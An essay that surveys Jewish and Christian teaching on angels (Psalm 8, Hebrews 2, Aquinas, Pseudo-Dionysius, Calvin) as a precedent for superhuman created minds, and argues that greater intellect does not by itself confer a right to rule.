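# Angels and the Hierarchy of Creatures as a Precedent for Superhuman Created Minds

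## Psalm 8, Hebrews 2 and the ranking of humans and angels

Jewish and Christian writers have long taught that angels are created minds that know more and can do more than humans but are not divine. They have disagreed since antiquity about what follows from this. Some hold that angels govern humans, others that angels serve them, and some expect humans to rank above the angels in the end.

Much of the argument about the ranking of humans and angels goes back to Psalm 8. The psalmist looks up at the moon and stars and asks why God should care about human beings. The psalm answers that God made them "a little lower than God", crowned them with glory and honor, gave them dominion over the works of his hands and put all things under their feet (*Psalms 8:5-6*, New Revised Standard Version). Other translations have "angels" or "heavenly beings" instead of "God". On those readings, humans rank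 below the inhabitants of heaven but are given rule over God's works, even though the inhabitants of heaven are also God's works.

AI systems now exceed most people at many intellectual tasks, and some writers have returned to angels as an earlier example of superior created minds. In Anglican Ink's *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan suggests that "angelic super-intelligence" offers a standard for testing claims about machines. He has taught a seminar pairing the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas on angels with modern papers on artificial intelligence. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, the Vatican's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, is more concerned with who rules, and argues that AI must never become humanity's master.

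### The Hebrew word

Translators disagree about the word *elohim* in Psalm 8. It is in verse 5 in most English Bibles and verse 6 in the Hebrew, where the psalm's heading counts as a verse. *Elohim* is plural in form, but biblical writers use it most often for the one God. They also use it for the gods of other peoples, for heavenly beings in general and, in the story of the medium at Endor, for the ghost of the prophet Samuel.

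Ancient translators disagreed about the verse. The Septuagint, the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, has "angels", as do the Syriac version and the Aramaic Targum. Three later Greek translators, Aquila, Symmachus and Theodotion, chose "God", and so did Jerome in the Latin version he made from the Hebrew. English Bibles also differ, with "angels" in the King James Version, "God" in the Revised Standard Version and "heavenly beings" in the English Standard Version.

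If the word is translated "God", the verse doesn't mention angels, and humans may rank directly below him. Either of the other renderings puts at least one rank of creatures between humans and God.

Psalms: Layer by Layer's *The Meaning of אֱלֹהִים in Psalm 8:6* collects the arguments for and against translating the word as "God". Commentators who prefer "God" note that *elohim* regularly means God elsewhere in the Psalms. They also see an echo of Genesis 1, where God creates humans in the image of *elohim* and gives them dominion over the animals. Frank-Lothar Hossfeld and Erich Zenger add that "glory and honour" are royal attributes, which psalmists ascribe to God and to kings but not to angels. The chief objection is that the psalmist is speaking to God, so "you made him a little lower than God" would switch from the second person to the third inside one clause. Bruce Waltke, a commentator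 on the Psalms, says that Hebrew poets do not normally do this.

"Angels" in the strict sense has weaker support, since most dictionaries of biblical Hebrew do not list that meaning for *elohim*. Ernst Hengstenberg, a nineteenth-century German commentator, also objected that the psalmist is celebrating the gift of sovereignty over the earth, and that it makes no sense to measure humans in that respect against angels, "who possess no such sovereignty". His objection holds only if the comparison concerns rule and angels rule nothing on earth. The second condition is doubtful, because the book of Daniel describes heavenly princes of Persia and Greece. Hengstenberg's contemporary Franz Delitzsch thought the comparison concerned nature, and that humans fall short of God and the angels because they are material beings and die. If he is right, much of the puzzle goes away, because humans rank below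 God and the angels because of their bodies but above the other animals because of their office.

The project's editors choose "heavenly beings", a class that includes both God and the angels. They cite Genesis again, where God says "Let us make man in our image" and most scholars take "us" to mean the heavenly court. Marvin Tate objected that *elohim* as a real plural usually refers to foreign gods or idols, which would be a poor measure of human greatness. This objection is much weaker if the class includes God. "Heavenly beings" therefore looks like the best rendering, and the Septuagint's "angels" is a narrower version of the same idea.

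*A Little Lower than Elohim*, an abstract for a conference paper, proposes translating the psalm's verb as "lowered" or "diminished" instead of "made lower", and reads the next clause as a contrast, "*but* with glory and honor you crown him". The Hebrew verbs for crowning and giving rule are in a form that can describe unfinished action, so human rule may still be under way. The psalmist has also just called the heavens the work of God's fingers, so "the works of your hands" that humans are given to rule might include the heavens and whoever lives there. Humans would then be on their way to ruling the beings they now rank below. This reading is bold, because the psalmist's list of what humans rule consists of sheep and cattle, wild animals, birds and fish, and includes nothing from heaven.

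### "A little" or "for a little while"

Hebrews, an anonymous early Christian letter in the New Testament, quotes Psalm 8 from the Septuagint, which has "angels". The Greek phrase for "a little", *brachy ti*, can refer to either degree or time. The NET Bible, which Biblia's *Hebrews 2:5–9* reproduces, has "lower than the angels for a little while" in the text and gives "a little lower" as the alternative in a note.

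Translators mostly think that the psalmist meant degree and that the writer of Hebrews meant time. Ellingworth and Nida (1983), in *Translation commentary on Hebrews 2:7*, base the reading of Hebrews on the verses after the quotation, which run in chronological order. God put Jesus below the angels for a while, Jesus now wears the crown, and his rule over all things is still to come. SIL, an organisation that supports Bible translation, recommends "a short time" in its notes on the verse. Robert Bratcher and William Reyburn's handbook on Psalms, quoted on translation.bible, describes the same shift in meaning. Martin Luther thought that even the Hebrew meant a period of time. The Wartburg Project's *Old Testament* follows him, and gives the literal wording as "You made him lack—God—a little" and Luther's sense as God forsaking Jesus for a little while.

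If the phrase measures degree, it describes a gap between humans and angels and gives no hint that the gap will close. If it measures time, the lower place comes to an end. A further possibility, for which Compton, in *Made Lower than Angels*, argues, is that humans did not start out below the angels at all, and that God put them there when they first sinned. The three readings give humans quite different histories:

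| Reading of *brachy ti* | Humans at creation | Humans now | Humans in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little lower, from creation | Slightly below angels | Still below, or further below | The phrase promises no change |
| Lower for a little while, from creation | Below angels for a time | Still below, for longer than first intended | Above angels |
| Lowered because of sin | Above angels | Below angels | Above angels again, permanently |

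Compton's case for a time limit is strong. In the first chapter of Hebrews, Jesus becomes superior to the angels when he takes his throne, so his crowning in the second chapter should also end his time below them.

Compton's case for an original human superiority is harder to accept. He argues that Hebrews treats glory and dominion as things humans had at creation, lost by sinning and will get back through Jesus, and that rank above the angels, which appears in the same quotation, should follow the same course. If humans had begun below the angels, returning to their original condition would leave them there, yet Jesus, who represents them, now ranks above the angels. But Hebrews may mean that humans will recover glory and dominion and also gain a rank they never had. Compton grants that Hebrews often has God replacing old arrangements with better ones, but answers that this need not apply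 to the state of humans before they sinned. This shows that his reading is possible, but not that it is what Hebrews means. He calls his reading a minority report.

All of this assumes that the author took the psalm to be about humanity. Jason Maston disputes that in *What is Man* (2021), arguing that Hebrews applies the psalm first to Jesus and that believers complete only two of the three stages of his path. If Maston is right, the chapter is weaker evidence that ordinary humans will outrank angels.

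The manuscripts of Hebrews also differ on whether the quotation includes the line about dominion over the works of God's hands. Several early and important ones include it, but the NET editors think a scribe added it to match the Septuagint. With or without the line, the quotation describes human rule, because it ends with all things under human control. The author then adds that "we do not yet see" this.

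### What an angel is

The English word "angel" comes from the Greek *angelos*, which, like the Hebrew *mal'akh*, means "messenger". The North African bishop Augustine (354–430) concluded that "angel" names an office and "spirit" names the nature of those who hold it. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes him and defines angels as purely spiritual creatures, without bodies, who have intelligence and will, are personal and immortal, and surpass all visible creatures in perfection.

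The idea that angels have no bodies is the later part of the definition. In Genesis, Abraham's heavenly visitors eat a meal, and biblical writers seldom discuss what such beings are made of. Hurley writes in *Angels and Monotheism* that scripture raised more questions about spirits than it answered. Theologians turned to philosophy and church tradition to resolve them. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of the Western church, declared that God had made a spiritual order of creatures and a bodily one, and then humans, who share in both.

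A similar view already existed in Judaism. In the *Guide for the Perplexed*, the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides called angels "intelligences without matter" whom God created. He argued that the prophets describe them with bodies because most people cannot believe in anything they cannot picture. A purely human form would have made angels look like God, whom the prophets also describe in human terms. The prophets therefore added wings, which belong to animals, to show that God is more perfect than angels, just as humans are more perfect than animals.

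Maimonides' code of Jewish law classifies creatures more formally, as OU Torah's *The Nature of God's Creations* summarises. Everything God made is matter and form that perish, like the bodies of humans and animals; matter and form that last, like the stars; or form without matter, like the angels. The human soul also lacks matter, so it still has to be distinguished from angels. A later Jewish work, Sefaria's *Derekh Hashem, Part One, On the Spiritual Realm*, does this by purpose, since God intends souls, but not angels, to enter bodies.

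### The ladder of creatures

These definitions fit into an older picture of creation as a ladder. In *The City of God*, Augustine ranks created things, leaving God, their maker, outside the ranking. Living things rank above lifeless ones, and those that feel, such as animals, rank above trees. Creatures with intelligence rank above cattle, and among them immortal angels rank above mortal humans. A teaching in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, explains why humans are in the middle. In the translation on Sefaria, humans resemble angels because they have intelligence, walk upright and speak the holy tongue, and they resemble animals because they eat and drink, multiply and produce excrement.

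Augustine did not think this order settled what a thing is worth. People also value things by their use, so they would rather have bread in the house than mice, and buyers often pay more for a horse than for a slave. He found a more important exception among creatures that can reason, among whom will and love count for so much that, "by the scale of justice, good men are of greater value than bad angels". An angel that turns to evil keeps its greater nature but ranks below a good human. *Hierarchies, Nature and Use*, a modern First Things commentary on the passage, applies the point to politics and concludes that even Augustine's heavenly city need not follow the ranking of natures.

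The Catholic Catechism places angels above all visible creatures, and a few paragraphs later it calls man "the summit of the Creator's work". The two statements are compatible because the second comes under the heading of the visible world, but either one read alone would mislead. Delitzsch wrote that humans hold together all created things because they unite mind and matter, and that in this respect their position is somewhat above the angels'.

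### Three questions about rank

To ask whether humans or angels are higher is to ask at least three things:

- Who is greater by nature, above all in intellect and power?
- Who has title to rule now, meaning authority that is rightful as well as effective?
- Who will rank higher in the end, in what both traditions call the world to come?

In Psalm 8, the ranking of humans and angels can differ depending on whether they are compared by nature, by rule or by their final state. If *elohim* means heavenly beings, the psalmist places them slightly above humans by nature. God grants humans rule over the animals, and the psalmist does not mention angels ruling anyone. The Hebrew contains nothing definite about the final state, unless its imperfect verbs point to it. In later rabbinic stories, angels ask the psalm's question, "what is man", when they object to God's favours to humans. Their objection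 makes sense only if God had granted humans something that their nature did not earn.

Hebrews 2 quotes the same lines from Psalm 8 in Greek but gives a different ranking, in which humans are below the angels only for a time. Humans have a right to dominion that they do not yet exercise, and God has not put the world to come under angels.

An argument from one of these questions to another therefore needs a further premise. Present rank indicates final rank only if God does not intend to change it. Greater intellect gives a right to rule only if wiser minds ought to govern less wise ones, and Aquinas thought God had ordered the whole of creation this way.

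## The case that higher minds rightly govern lower ones

Aquinas (1225–1274) took much of his picture of heaven from a Christian author whom scholars now call Pseudo-Dionysius. Late in the fifth century, this author published several books in Greek under the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, an Athenian whom Paul converts in the New Testament. Medieval readers believed the name was genuine and gave the books almost the authority of the apostles. Hurley describes Pseudo-Dionysius as a Neoplatonist, one of the late followers of Plato who held that all things come from a single divine source and return to it by stages.

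### Nine orders of angels

In *The Celestial Hierarchy*, Pseudo-Dionysius arranges the Bible's names for heavenly beings into nine orders, in three groups of three. The seraphim, cherubim and thrones have direct contact with God. The dominations, virtues and powers rank below them, and the principalities, archangels and angels, who deal with humans, rank lowest. "Angel" is therefore the name of both the lowest order and all nine orders together.

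Pseudo-Dionysius seems to have invented the word "hierarchy", by which he meant a sacred order that makes each of its members as much like God as possible. Bonino (2024), in *Angels in Christian Theology*, compares this to a cascade of light, in which each order receives light from the order above and passes it to the order below. Higher angels purify lower ones by freeing them from ignorance, illuminate them by giving them knowledge from God, and perfect them by leading them to fuller knowledge. The lowest angels pass the light on to the church, which has ranks of its own.

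On this account, superiors rule mainly by sharing what they have. In Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas, a higher angel tries to give lower angels all its knowledge, and stays higher only because they cannot take it all in. A teacher of young pupils is in a similar position.

One passage in Isaiah was awkward for Pseudo-Dionysius. A seraph touches the prophet's lips with a burning coal and takes away his guilt, although seraphim should have no direct dealings with humans. He suggested that an angel of the lowest order did it, and that Isaiah called this angel a seraph because it purified him with fire. Alternatively, the angel used a power that had come down from God through the seraphim, and gave them the credit. Aquinas, in *Summa Contra Gentiles*, a long defence of Christian belief by argument, holds as a general rule that lower angels do everything through the power of higher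 ones. He also gives each order its own work:

| Group | Order | Work, according to Aquinas |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Seraphim | See God's plan in its final purpose, which is God's goodness |
| Highest | Cherubim | See the plan in God's own nature |
| Highest | Thrones | Consider God's judgments in themselves |
| Middle | Dominations | Prescribe what the others carry out |
| Middle | Virtues | Move the heavens and take part in miracles |
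| Middle | Powers | Hold back whatever would disturb the order |
| Lowest | Principalities | Look after peoples and kingdoms |
| Lowest | Archangels | Announce what everyone should believe and practise |
| Lowest | Angels | Look after individual people |

The details of the angelic ranking rest on thin evidence. The names come from different books of the Bible, and Ephesians and Colossians list them in different orders. Pope Gregory the Great swapped the virtues and the principalities in Dionysius's ranking. Aquinas thought the two rankings differed only slightly, while Dante imagined Gregory arriving in heaven and laughing at his own mistake. The Protestant reformer John Calvin called Dionysius's account "pure babble" and wanted Christians to keep to what the Bible tells them about angels. His objection is a good one against the nine orders, but it is weaker against the principle that higher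 minds govern lower ones, because Aquinas also argued for that principle on other grounds.

### How angels know

Humans learn through their senses and then reason from what they know to what they do not. Aquinas thought that angels, which have no bodies, must instead know through ideas of things that God gave them when he created them. Bonino describes these ideas as a share in God's own knowledge. Aquinas called them forms, meaning whatever in a mind allows it to know a thing of a certain kind.

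Angels also see a conclusion as soon as they see the premises. A geometry student has to work through a proof to learn that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but an angel would see this just by knowing what a triangle is.

The higher an angel is, the fewer forms it needs to understand things. Aquinas explained this in the *Summa Theologiae*, his survey of theology, by comparing people who need every detail spelled out with people who understand a great deal from a few points. Human general ideas are usually vague, since someone who knows only that a thing is an animal knows little about it, but an angel's general ideas include the particulars. Aquinas wrote that the highest angels know God's plan "down to its singular details", and each lower mind knows fewer of them. Humans, the lowest minds, start with only the most general truths.

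Angels do not know everything. They cannot foresee events that depend on free choice or chance. Bonino writes that each of their ideas covers only part of reality, so they have to think of things in succession. Ombres (2005), in *God, Angels and Us*, points out that even angels who see God do not know all his secrets.

Angels cannot read the thoughts of the heart. Aquinas allowed that an angel can infer a thought from its effects, as a doctor can detect strong feeling from a patient's pulse, and that angels do this far better than humans. But what people are thinking about depends on their will, which only God can access, so even an angel has to judge a person from the outside.

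In a passage reproduced by CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Aquinas argues that human knowledge must take its direction from the angels, because they see the natures of things directly and cannot be wrong about them, while humans have to work out those natures from their effects. His translator, the English Jesuit Joseph Rickaby, added a note that begins "Is this true?" The question is fair because one mind can know something better than another without the weaker mind depending on the stronger. Aquinas was more moderate elsewhere. He thought that God gives humans natural reason directly and that angels only strengthen it, though he also thought that without their help it is too weak to give people full knowledge of what matters to them.

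### From greater knowledge to government

Aquinas's argument for government by angels begins with the claim that God himself plans everything, down to the smallest event. Human rulers leave details to subordinates because they lack the knowledge or the time, and God lacks neither. If God gave his subordinates only general rules, they would meet cases the rules did not fit and would have to decide when to set the rules aside, a decision that belongs to the lawmaker. Aquinas concludes that God must decide the particular cases too, and he calls those who govern under God "executors of His providence". He was rejecting a view he attributed to Plato, that the highest God provides for the world in general and leaves human affairs to lesser spirits.

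A God who plans everything could presumably do everything himself. Aquinas argues that God governs through creatures because a ruler has greater dignity when he has many ministers, and because in a good order those who have more share with those who have less. Bonino stresses another of Aquinas's reasons, that God works through creatures out of generosity, to give them the dignity of being causes themselves.

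Aquinas next argues that creatures with minds should direct the rest. Governing requires both understanding an order and being able to bring it about, and only creatures with minds can do both. For example, navigation directs shipbuilding because the navigator knows what the ship is for. Tools can't understand the plan, so people just use them.

He then applies similar reasoning to minds of different strength. Powers with a wide scope direct narrower ones, and higher minds have wider ideas. In New Advent's *Question 110. How angels act on bodies*, an English text of part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he gives the example of a king, whose power extends over the whole realm and directs the power of a bailiff. He also argues that minds closer to God direct minds further from God, just as a science that supplies principles directs a science that borrows them. Finally, because God's wisdom governs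 everything, minds that receive more of it are fit to govern minds that receive less.

Aquinas extends the argument to human society. In Vernon Bourke's translation of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, people who excel in understanding "naturally gain control", while people with weak understanding and strong bodies seem naturally suited to service. Rickaby's version, Thomistica's *Of God and His Creatures*, has the first group "naturally take the command". The rest of the passage shows that Aquinas approved of this arrangement as well as describing it. He calls it a disorder when someone rules by bodily strength, or because of other people's feelings, instead of by understanding.

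Aquinas took the division between natural rulers and natural servants from Aristotle, who used it to defend slavery, and it is the least attractive part of the argument. But Aquinas does not tell wise people to overthrow foolish rulers. He says that God permits fools to rule, though this is a disorder, and that they rule weakly unless the wise advise them. He adds that those who give advice in a sense govern those who take it, and quotes a proverb about a wise servant who rules over foolish sons. On this view, a wiser mind can govern by advising those who hold office.

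Rickaby suspected that Aquinas took this order of rule from the politics of his own time. In a note in CCEL's *That Intelligent Creatures are the Medium through which other Creatures are governed*, he compares the descent from highest to lowest with feudalism and says that Aquinas worked out the order of nature on that principle. The suspicion is reasonable, since Aquinas uses kings, bailiffs and generals as examples. But Pseudo-Dionysius had described the same descent several centuries before feudalism, and he got it from Greek philosophy. Even if Rickaby were right about the source, Aquinas's arguments could still be sound. His examples would be weaker, though, because a reader who sees nothing natural in the relation between king and bailiff will not learn much about angels from it.

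### What angels can do to the world and to people

Angels govern the physical world in Aquinas's scheme, but matter does not obey their mere will. They cannot give a thing its nature, but they can move things from place to place and bring natural causes together to produce results that those causes would not have produced alone. Aquinas compares them with a cook, who cannot control fire by wishing but can regulate it to make a dish that the fire could not have made by itself. Angels also cannot work miracles by their own power, because a miracle goes beyond the whole order of creation, which includes angels.

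Most of this physical work no longer seems necessary. Aquinas thought that spiritual beings moved the stars and planets, but astronomers now explain those motions without them. Bonino, who defends belief in angels, concedes that scientists may never need or detect angelic action. He thinks such action can complete a scientific explanation but not replace one.

In New Advent's *Question 111. The action of the angels on man*, Aquinas says that an angel enlightens people by strengthening their understanding and by presenting truths to them in images, because human minds cannot grasp pure truth without images. The angel produces these images by moving the bodily fluids that, in the medicine of Aquinas's day, carried impressions from the senses to the imagination. It can use only what the senses have already supplied, so it could not make someone born blind imagine colour. People may not know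 that this help came from an angel.

The most important limit is that only God can change the will from within, because he created it and inclined it towards the good. An angel, like another human, can make something look good to a person, which Aquinas calls persuasion. An angel can also stir up a passion such as anger or desire. Neither forces a choice, since the will remains free to consent to the passion or resist it.

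Angels act on the world only when God sends them, and according to Catholic Treasury Network, he sends members of the five lower orders. The highest angels remain before his throne and tell the others what they see there. As Ombres explains, an angel is in a place when it applies its power there, so it does not travel as a body does.

### A guardian angel and a theft

Suppose a bookkeeper is about to transfer her employer's money to her own account. According to New Advent's *Question 113. The guardianship of the good angels*, she has had a guardian angel since birth, whatever her religion. Aquinas thought people need guardians because passion weakens their attachment to what is good, and because they know general moral rules but apply them badly. The bookkeeper knows that stealing is wrong, but she may have told herself that this is a loan.

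The angel can see what she is doing and can probably tell from her pulse that she is nervous, but it cannot look into her will to see whether she has finally decided. It can strengthen her understanding, so that she recognises the transfer as theft, or bring an image to her mind, perhaps her employer's face when he opens the accounts. By Aquinas's principles it could also stir fear. It can hold off any demon encouraging her. She might experience all this only as second thoughts.

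The angel cannot make her want to stop. It also cannot produce a thought in her directly, because her will controls what she thinks about. Aquinas says this about demons, but his reason applies equally to good angels.

The angel also has powers it may not use on its own authority. Angels can move objects and affect the senses, and in Genesis the angels at Sodom strike a crowd with blindness. The bookkeeper's guardian could presumably dazzle her or break the computer. Aquinas considers the objection that guardians must be negligent if they let people sin when they could appear to them or work some wonder. He replies that the fault lies with the people who sin, who turn away from the angel's prompting just as they turn away from their own natural sense of what is good. Angels appear visibly by a special grace of God. A guardian never abandons anyone completely, but it sometimes lets a person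 fall into sin "according to the ordering of Divine judgments". So unless God's plan includes preventing the theft, the bookkeeper's angel may only prompt her, even if it could easily stop her.

An employee and her employer each have a guardian angel, though their interests conflict. Aquinas discusses such a conflict in the book of Daniel, where the prince of Persia resists another heavenly being for twenty-one days. Gregory the Great took this prince to be a good angel in charge of Persia. Aquinas explains that, on this reading, the two angels' wills agree, but the people they guard deserve different things. Neither angel knows what God has decided until he tells them, so they have to ask him.

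If the bookkeeper takes the money, her angel does not grieve. Aquinas reasons that people grieve over what happens against their will, and nothing happens against the will of an angel that wants only what God's justice does or permits. He compares the angel to a sailor who would not normally want to lose his cargo but chooses to throw it overboard in a storm. Aquinas could hardly say otherwise, because an angel that grieved over what God had permitted would want something other than what God wants, but many people would find this cold in a guardian. The angel goes on guarding her until she dies. At the judgment it gives evidence about human weakness but is not itself on trial.

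### Does greater intellect give a right to rule?

Aquinas thought humans rightly rule animals partly because humans are higher. If rank alone gave a right to rule, angels might have the same rights over humans that humans have over cattle. Aquinas blocks this inference in his discussion of Adam's position before the first sin.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether Adam was master of all other creatures. He answers that each human contains something of everything in creation. Reason makes humans like angels, the senses make them like animals, growth makes them like plants, and the body itself makes them like lifeless things. Adam's authority over other creatures matched his reason's authority over these parts of himself, so he commanded animals and used plants. But reason is the master in a human being, not the subject, so Adam had no authority over angels, whom humans resemble through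 reason. Aquinas therefore takes the dominion over "every creature" that God gives humans in Genesis to cover only creatures not made in God's image.

The same discussion limits what one rational creature may do to another. Aquinas says a master uses slaves for his own purposes, whereas someone who governs free people directs them towards their own welfare or the common good. Only the second kind of authority could have existed among humans before sin, when nobody would have suffered the pain of giving up to another what ought to be their own. A chapter title in *Contra Gentiles* extends the principle to all rational creatures, which God governs "for their own sakes". Angels may therefore direct humans, but may not use them as a master uses slaves.

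Ombres compares humans under the care of angels to lions in Africa, which live free without knowing how much they depend on human protection. The comparison fits people who do not notice their angels well, but it is misleading about the purpose of the care, because Aquinas thought animals exist for human use and did not think humans exist for the use of angels.

Aquinas also holds that people with superior knowledge must use it for others. If some people had surpassed others in knowledge and virtue before the first sin, he writes, this "would not have been fitting" unless their gifts had benefited the rest. He quotes Augustine's remark that just people command through "the service of counsel", not out of a love of domineering. On this view, greater knowledge justifies authority over others only as a way of fulfilling that duty.

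In three places in the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas concludes that higher minds are capable of ruling lower ones, then says that they do rule them. Capability alone does not establish this, but an earlier chapter supplies the missing premise. When God gives a creature a power, Aquinas argues, he also directs that creature towards the effect of the power, and the power of intellect is fit for ordering and ruling. The conclusion therefore depends on God intending higher minds to govern. Someone who rejects this premise can agree that angels are wiser than humans and still question whether they were appointed to govern them.

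In other passages, Aquinas makes an angel's authority depend heavily on God's appointment. He says that every angel, even the least, has a higher power than any kind of physical thing, so its nature makes it no fitter to preside over animals than over plants. God's wisdom decides which angel rules what. Aquinas also compares every creature's power to that of a private person in a city, and God's justice to the city's public law. By this comparison, even the highest angel has no public authority of its own, although it may exercise God's.

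Demons show even more clearly that greater intellect is not enough to give a right to rule. A fallen angel keeps its nature, so some demons are naturally greater than many good angels. Yet in the New Advent text, all the angels of the lowest order can coerce demons. Aquinas explains elsewhere in the *Summa Theologiae* that a good angel may govern a demon of higher nature because God's justice, to which the good angel holds, is stronger than any angel's natural power.

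Aquinas's remarks on foolish rulers are the best evidence that higher minds rightly govern lower ones. If it is a disorder for a fool to rule, greater understanding must count for something in deciding who ought to rule. But the remarks support a claim about whom it is best to appoint, and someone who would govern better than the present ruler does not hold the office for that reason. Aquinas's remedy is for wise people to advise the fool, who remains the rightful ruler.

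For Aquinas, then, greater intellect makes angels suited to govern, but their right to govern comes from God. The principle that the higher should rule the lower seems to support a stronger conclusion, but this one fits the rest of what he says. A guardian angel with an independent right to rule would not need to consult God about every conflict, or to stand by during a theft it could stop.

Guardian angels' rule over humans is also temporary. Aquinas compared human life to a dangerous road where travellers need a guard until they arrive. In his account, nobody has a guardian angel after death, and a person who reaches God's kingdom has an angel "to reign with him". Aquinas thought that some humans would by then equal the angels in glory.

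## The case that angels serve and humans are meant to rule

Aquinas held that a guardian angel's task ends when the person it guards dies. Hebrews limits the authority of angels more broadly. It says that God has not put the world to come under angels, then quotes Psalm 8, in which God puts everything under human feet.

### The argument of Hebrews 1 and 2

The letter begins with Jesus, whom the writer calls God's Son. After dealing with human sins, the Son sat down at God's right hand and became superior to the angels. The writer supports this with seven quotations from older scripture, some originally about the kings of Israel and others about God.

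| Hebrews | Passage quoted | What the writer takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | Psalm 2:7 and 2 Samuel 7:14 | God calls Jesus his son, which he never called any angel |
| 1:6 | Deuteronomy 32:43 | God tells the angels to worship the Son |
| 1:7 | Psalm 104:4 | God makes his angels winds and his servants flames of fire |
| 1:8-9 | Psalm 45:6-7 | The Son has a lasting throne, and God has set him above his companions |
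| 1:10-12 | Psalm 102:25-27 | The Son founded the earth and will outlast it |
| 1:13 | Psalm 110:1 | God invites the Son, and no angel, to sit at his right hand until his enemies are his footstool |

Most of these quotations concern office. A king has a throne, and whoever sits at a ruler's right hand shares in the rule. Angels do not sit there, because God sends them out on errands. In the English text that accompanies Calvin's commentary, *Hebrews 1:10-14*, the writer ends the chapter by asking rhetorically whether all angels are "ministering spirits", sent to help the people who will inherit salvation.

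Angels do not necessarily rank below the people they help. Nurses look after patients but take their orders from the hospital. Compton makes a similar point in a note, suggesting that the verse may mean believers no longer rank below the angels, or may leave believers' rank as it was, because it is God who sends the angels.

The second chapter of Hebrews opens by warning people not to ignore the message that Jesus announced. God punished everyone who broke an earlier message announced by angels, which the notes in the *New American Bible* (2002) identify as the law of Moses, so people who ignore Jesus's message can expect worse. This argument works only if the angels' message was binding, so the writer is not belittling angels when he ranks them below the Son.

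Hebrews 2:5 says that "it was not to angels" that God subjected the world to come. The passage then quotes Psalm 8 as far as "under his feet" and omits the sheep, cattle, birds and fish that come next in the psalm. Without the animals, "all things" has no obvious limit, and the passage adds that God left nothing out, so the angels would seem to be included.

In verse 8, the writer concedes that nobody yet sees all things under human control. But believers do see Jesus, whom God placed below the angels for a little while and has now crowned "because he suffered death" (verse 9). The next verses explain why he had to be human. He was leading many children to glory, and he shared their flesh and blood so that he could defeat the devil by dying. The writer says he came to help the descendants of Abraham, not angels.

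### Who is "him" in verse 8?

The Greek of verse 8 says that we do not yet see all things subject to "him". The psalm uses the singular for both "man" and "the son of man", so the pronoun could refer to humanity or to Jesus. The New International Version and the New Revised Standard Version translate it as "them", which makes it refer to humanity.

The *New American Bible* prints "him", and its notes favour taking the word to mean Jesus. Paul applies the same psalm to Jesus in 1 Corinthians, as does Ephesians, so the editors suspect that Christians commonly read it this way, perhaps because Jesus was known as the Son of Man. On this reading Jesus already controls everything, although his followers cannot see it yet.

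Compton argues that the pronoun refers to humanity. If the writer had meant only Jesus, Compton says, he would have named him first and used the pronoun afterwards: we do not see everything subject to Jesus, but we do see him crowned. Instead the pronoun comes first, as though Jesus were one member of a larger group. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Compton also thinks the writer held back the name of Jesus for dramatic effect, and a writer doing that could put the pronoun first whether it meant humanity or only Jesus. Verse 10 is better evidence, because there Jesus brings "many children" to the glory that the psalm describes.

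Compton also argues that Hebrews turns the psalm into a promise. A writer who meant only that humans had lost their dominion would have said that they no longer have it, but Hebrews has "not yet", which implies that they will. The glory in the psalm is also still to come for most people, since Jesus received it only after dying and his followers have not received it. Compton suggests that the writer stressed dominion because his readers had suffered for their faith and would have felt the lack of dominion painfully. He compares this to a complaint in 4 Ezra, a Jewish work of about the same period, whose author wonders why Israel does not possess the world if God made the world for its sake.

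According to Compton, Jesus could receive the psalm's glory for others only by dying for them, so sin must have stood in the way. The psalmist never mentions sin. Read on its own, the psalm is a poet's praise to God for the place humans already have. The case for future human rule over the angels therefore rests mainly on Hebrews and its writer's belief that Jesus has already begun to fulfil the psalm.

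### Paul on angels

Paul, whose letters are probably older than Hebrews, also expected the order of creatures to change. Christians in Corinth were suing one another before pagan judges. In 1 Corinthians 6:3, Paul asks whether they do not know that they will judge angels, and argues that they should therefore be able to settle everyday disputes themselves. He does not explain the idea, as if his readers had heard it before. He may mean only fallen angels, whose judgment other New Testament writers mention. Even Aquinas could easily accept that reading. He thought that God's justice let a good angel rule a demon of higher nature, and the same reasoning could apply to good humans. The claim would be much bolder if Paul meant all angels, but the verse is too short to show that he did.

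In 1 Corinthians 15:24-28 Paul writes that at the end of history Christ abolishes every rule, authority and power, and hands the kingdom over to God the Father. Paul quotes the line from Psalm 8 about all things being under "his feet", applies it to Christ, and remarks that "all things" obviously does not include God. Then the Son himself becomes subject to God, so in this account even the highest ruler holds his authority temporarily and for a purpose.

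Interpreters disagree about whether the powers that Christ abolishes include good angels. Paul calls the things under Christ's feet "enemies" and names death as the last of them, which suggests he was thinking of hostile powers. But Aquinas applied the passage to good angels too, in *Whether the orders will outlast the Day of Judgment*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*. Later in the same work, when asking whether some demons have authority over others, he quotes a medieval comment on the verse, according to which angels will preside over angels, humans over humans and demons over demons for as long as the world lasts.

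Galatians is more helpful on how a temporary authority might work. Paul writes in 3:19 that the law of Moses came through angels and that God added it until a promised descendant arrived. He compares the law to the slave who supervised a boy in a Greek or Roman household. He then describes a child heir who owns the whole estate but must obey guardians and managers until the date his father has set.

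This comparison fits the position in Hebrews very well. The guardians know more than the child and are right to give him orders, but their authority ends even though they have done nothing wrong and the child has not become wiser than they are. But Paul is talking about the law, so extending the comparison to the angels who delivered it is an inference, though not a large one.

### Calvin and the fellow servant

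At the end of Revelation, John falls down to worship the angel who has shown him his visions. The angel stops him, calls itself his "fellow servant" and tells him to worship God (22:8-9). A similar scene occurs in chapter 19. The angel has shown John things he could not have found out for himself, but it refuses his worship because they serve the same master.

Calvin uses this scene as a warning in *In the Creation of the World, and All Things in It*, a chapter of his *Institutes of the Christian Religion*. He thought people are very prone to worship angels, because God's glory shows in them, and then to thank angels for what God has given. He also rejected Dionysius's nine orders and complained that Dionysius wrote as if he were describing what he had seen in heaven. Paul, who was actually carried up to the third heaven, held that nobody may tell such secrets.

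According to Calvin, scripture's teaching about angels is mostly about service. Angels are "the ministers and dispensers of the divine bounty towards us", who guard people, fight the devil and carry messages. He also thought that they govern. In his view, scripture calls some of them principalities and powers because God administers the world through them, and the princes in the book of Daniel are "a kind of presidents" over kingdoms. He was less sure about personal guardian angels, and wrote that anyone who is not satisfied to have all the angels watching over him will gain nothing from knowing that one of them is his own.

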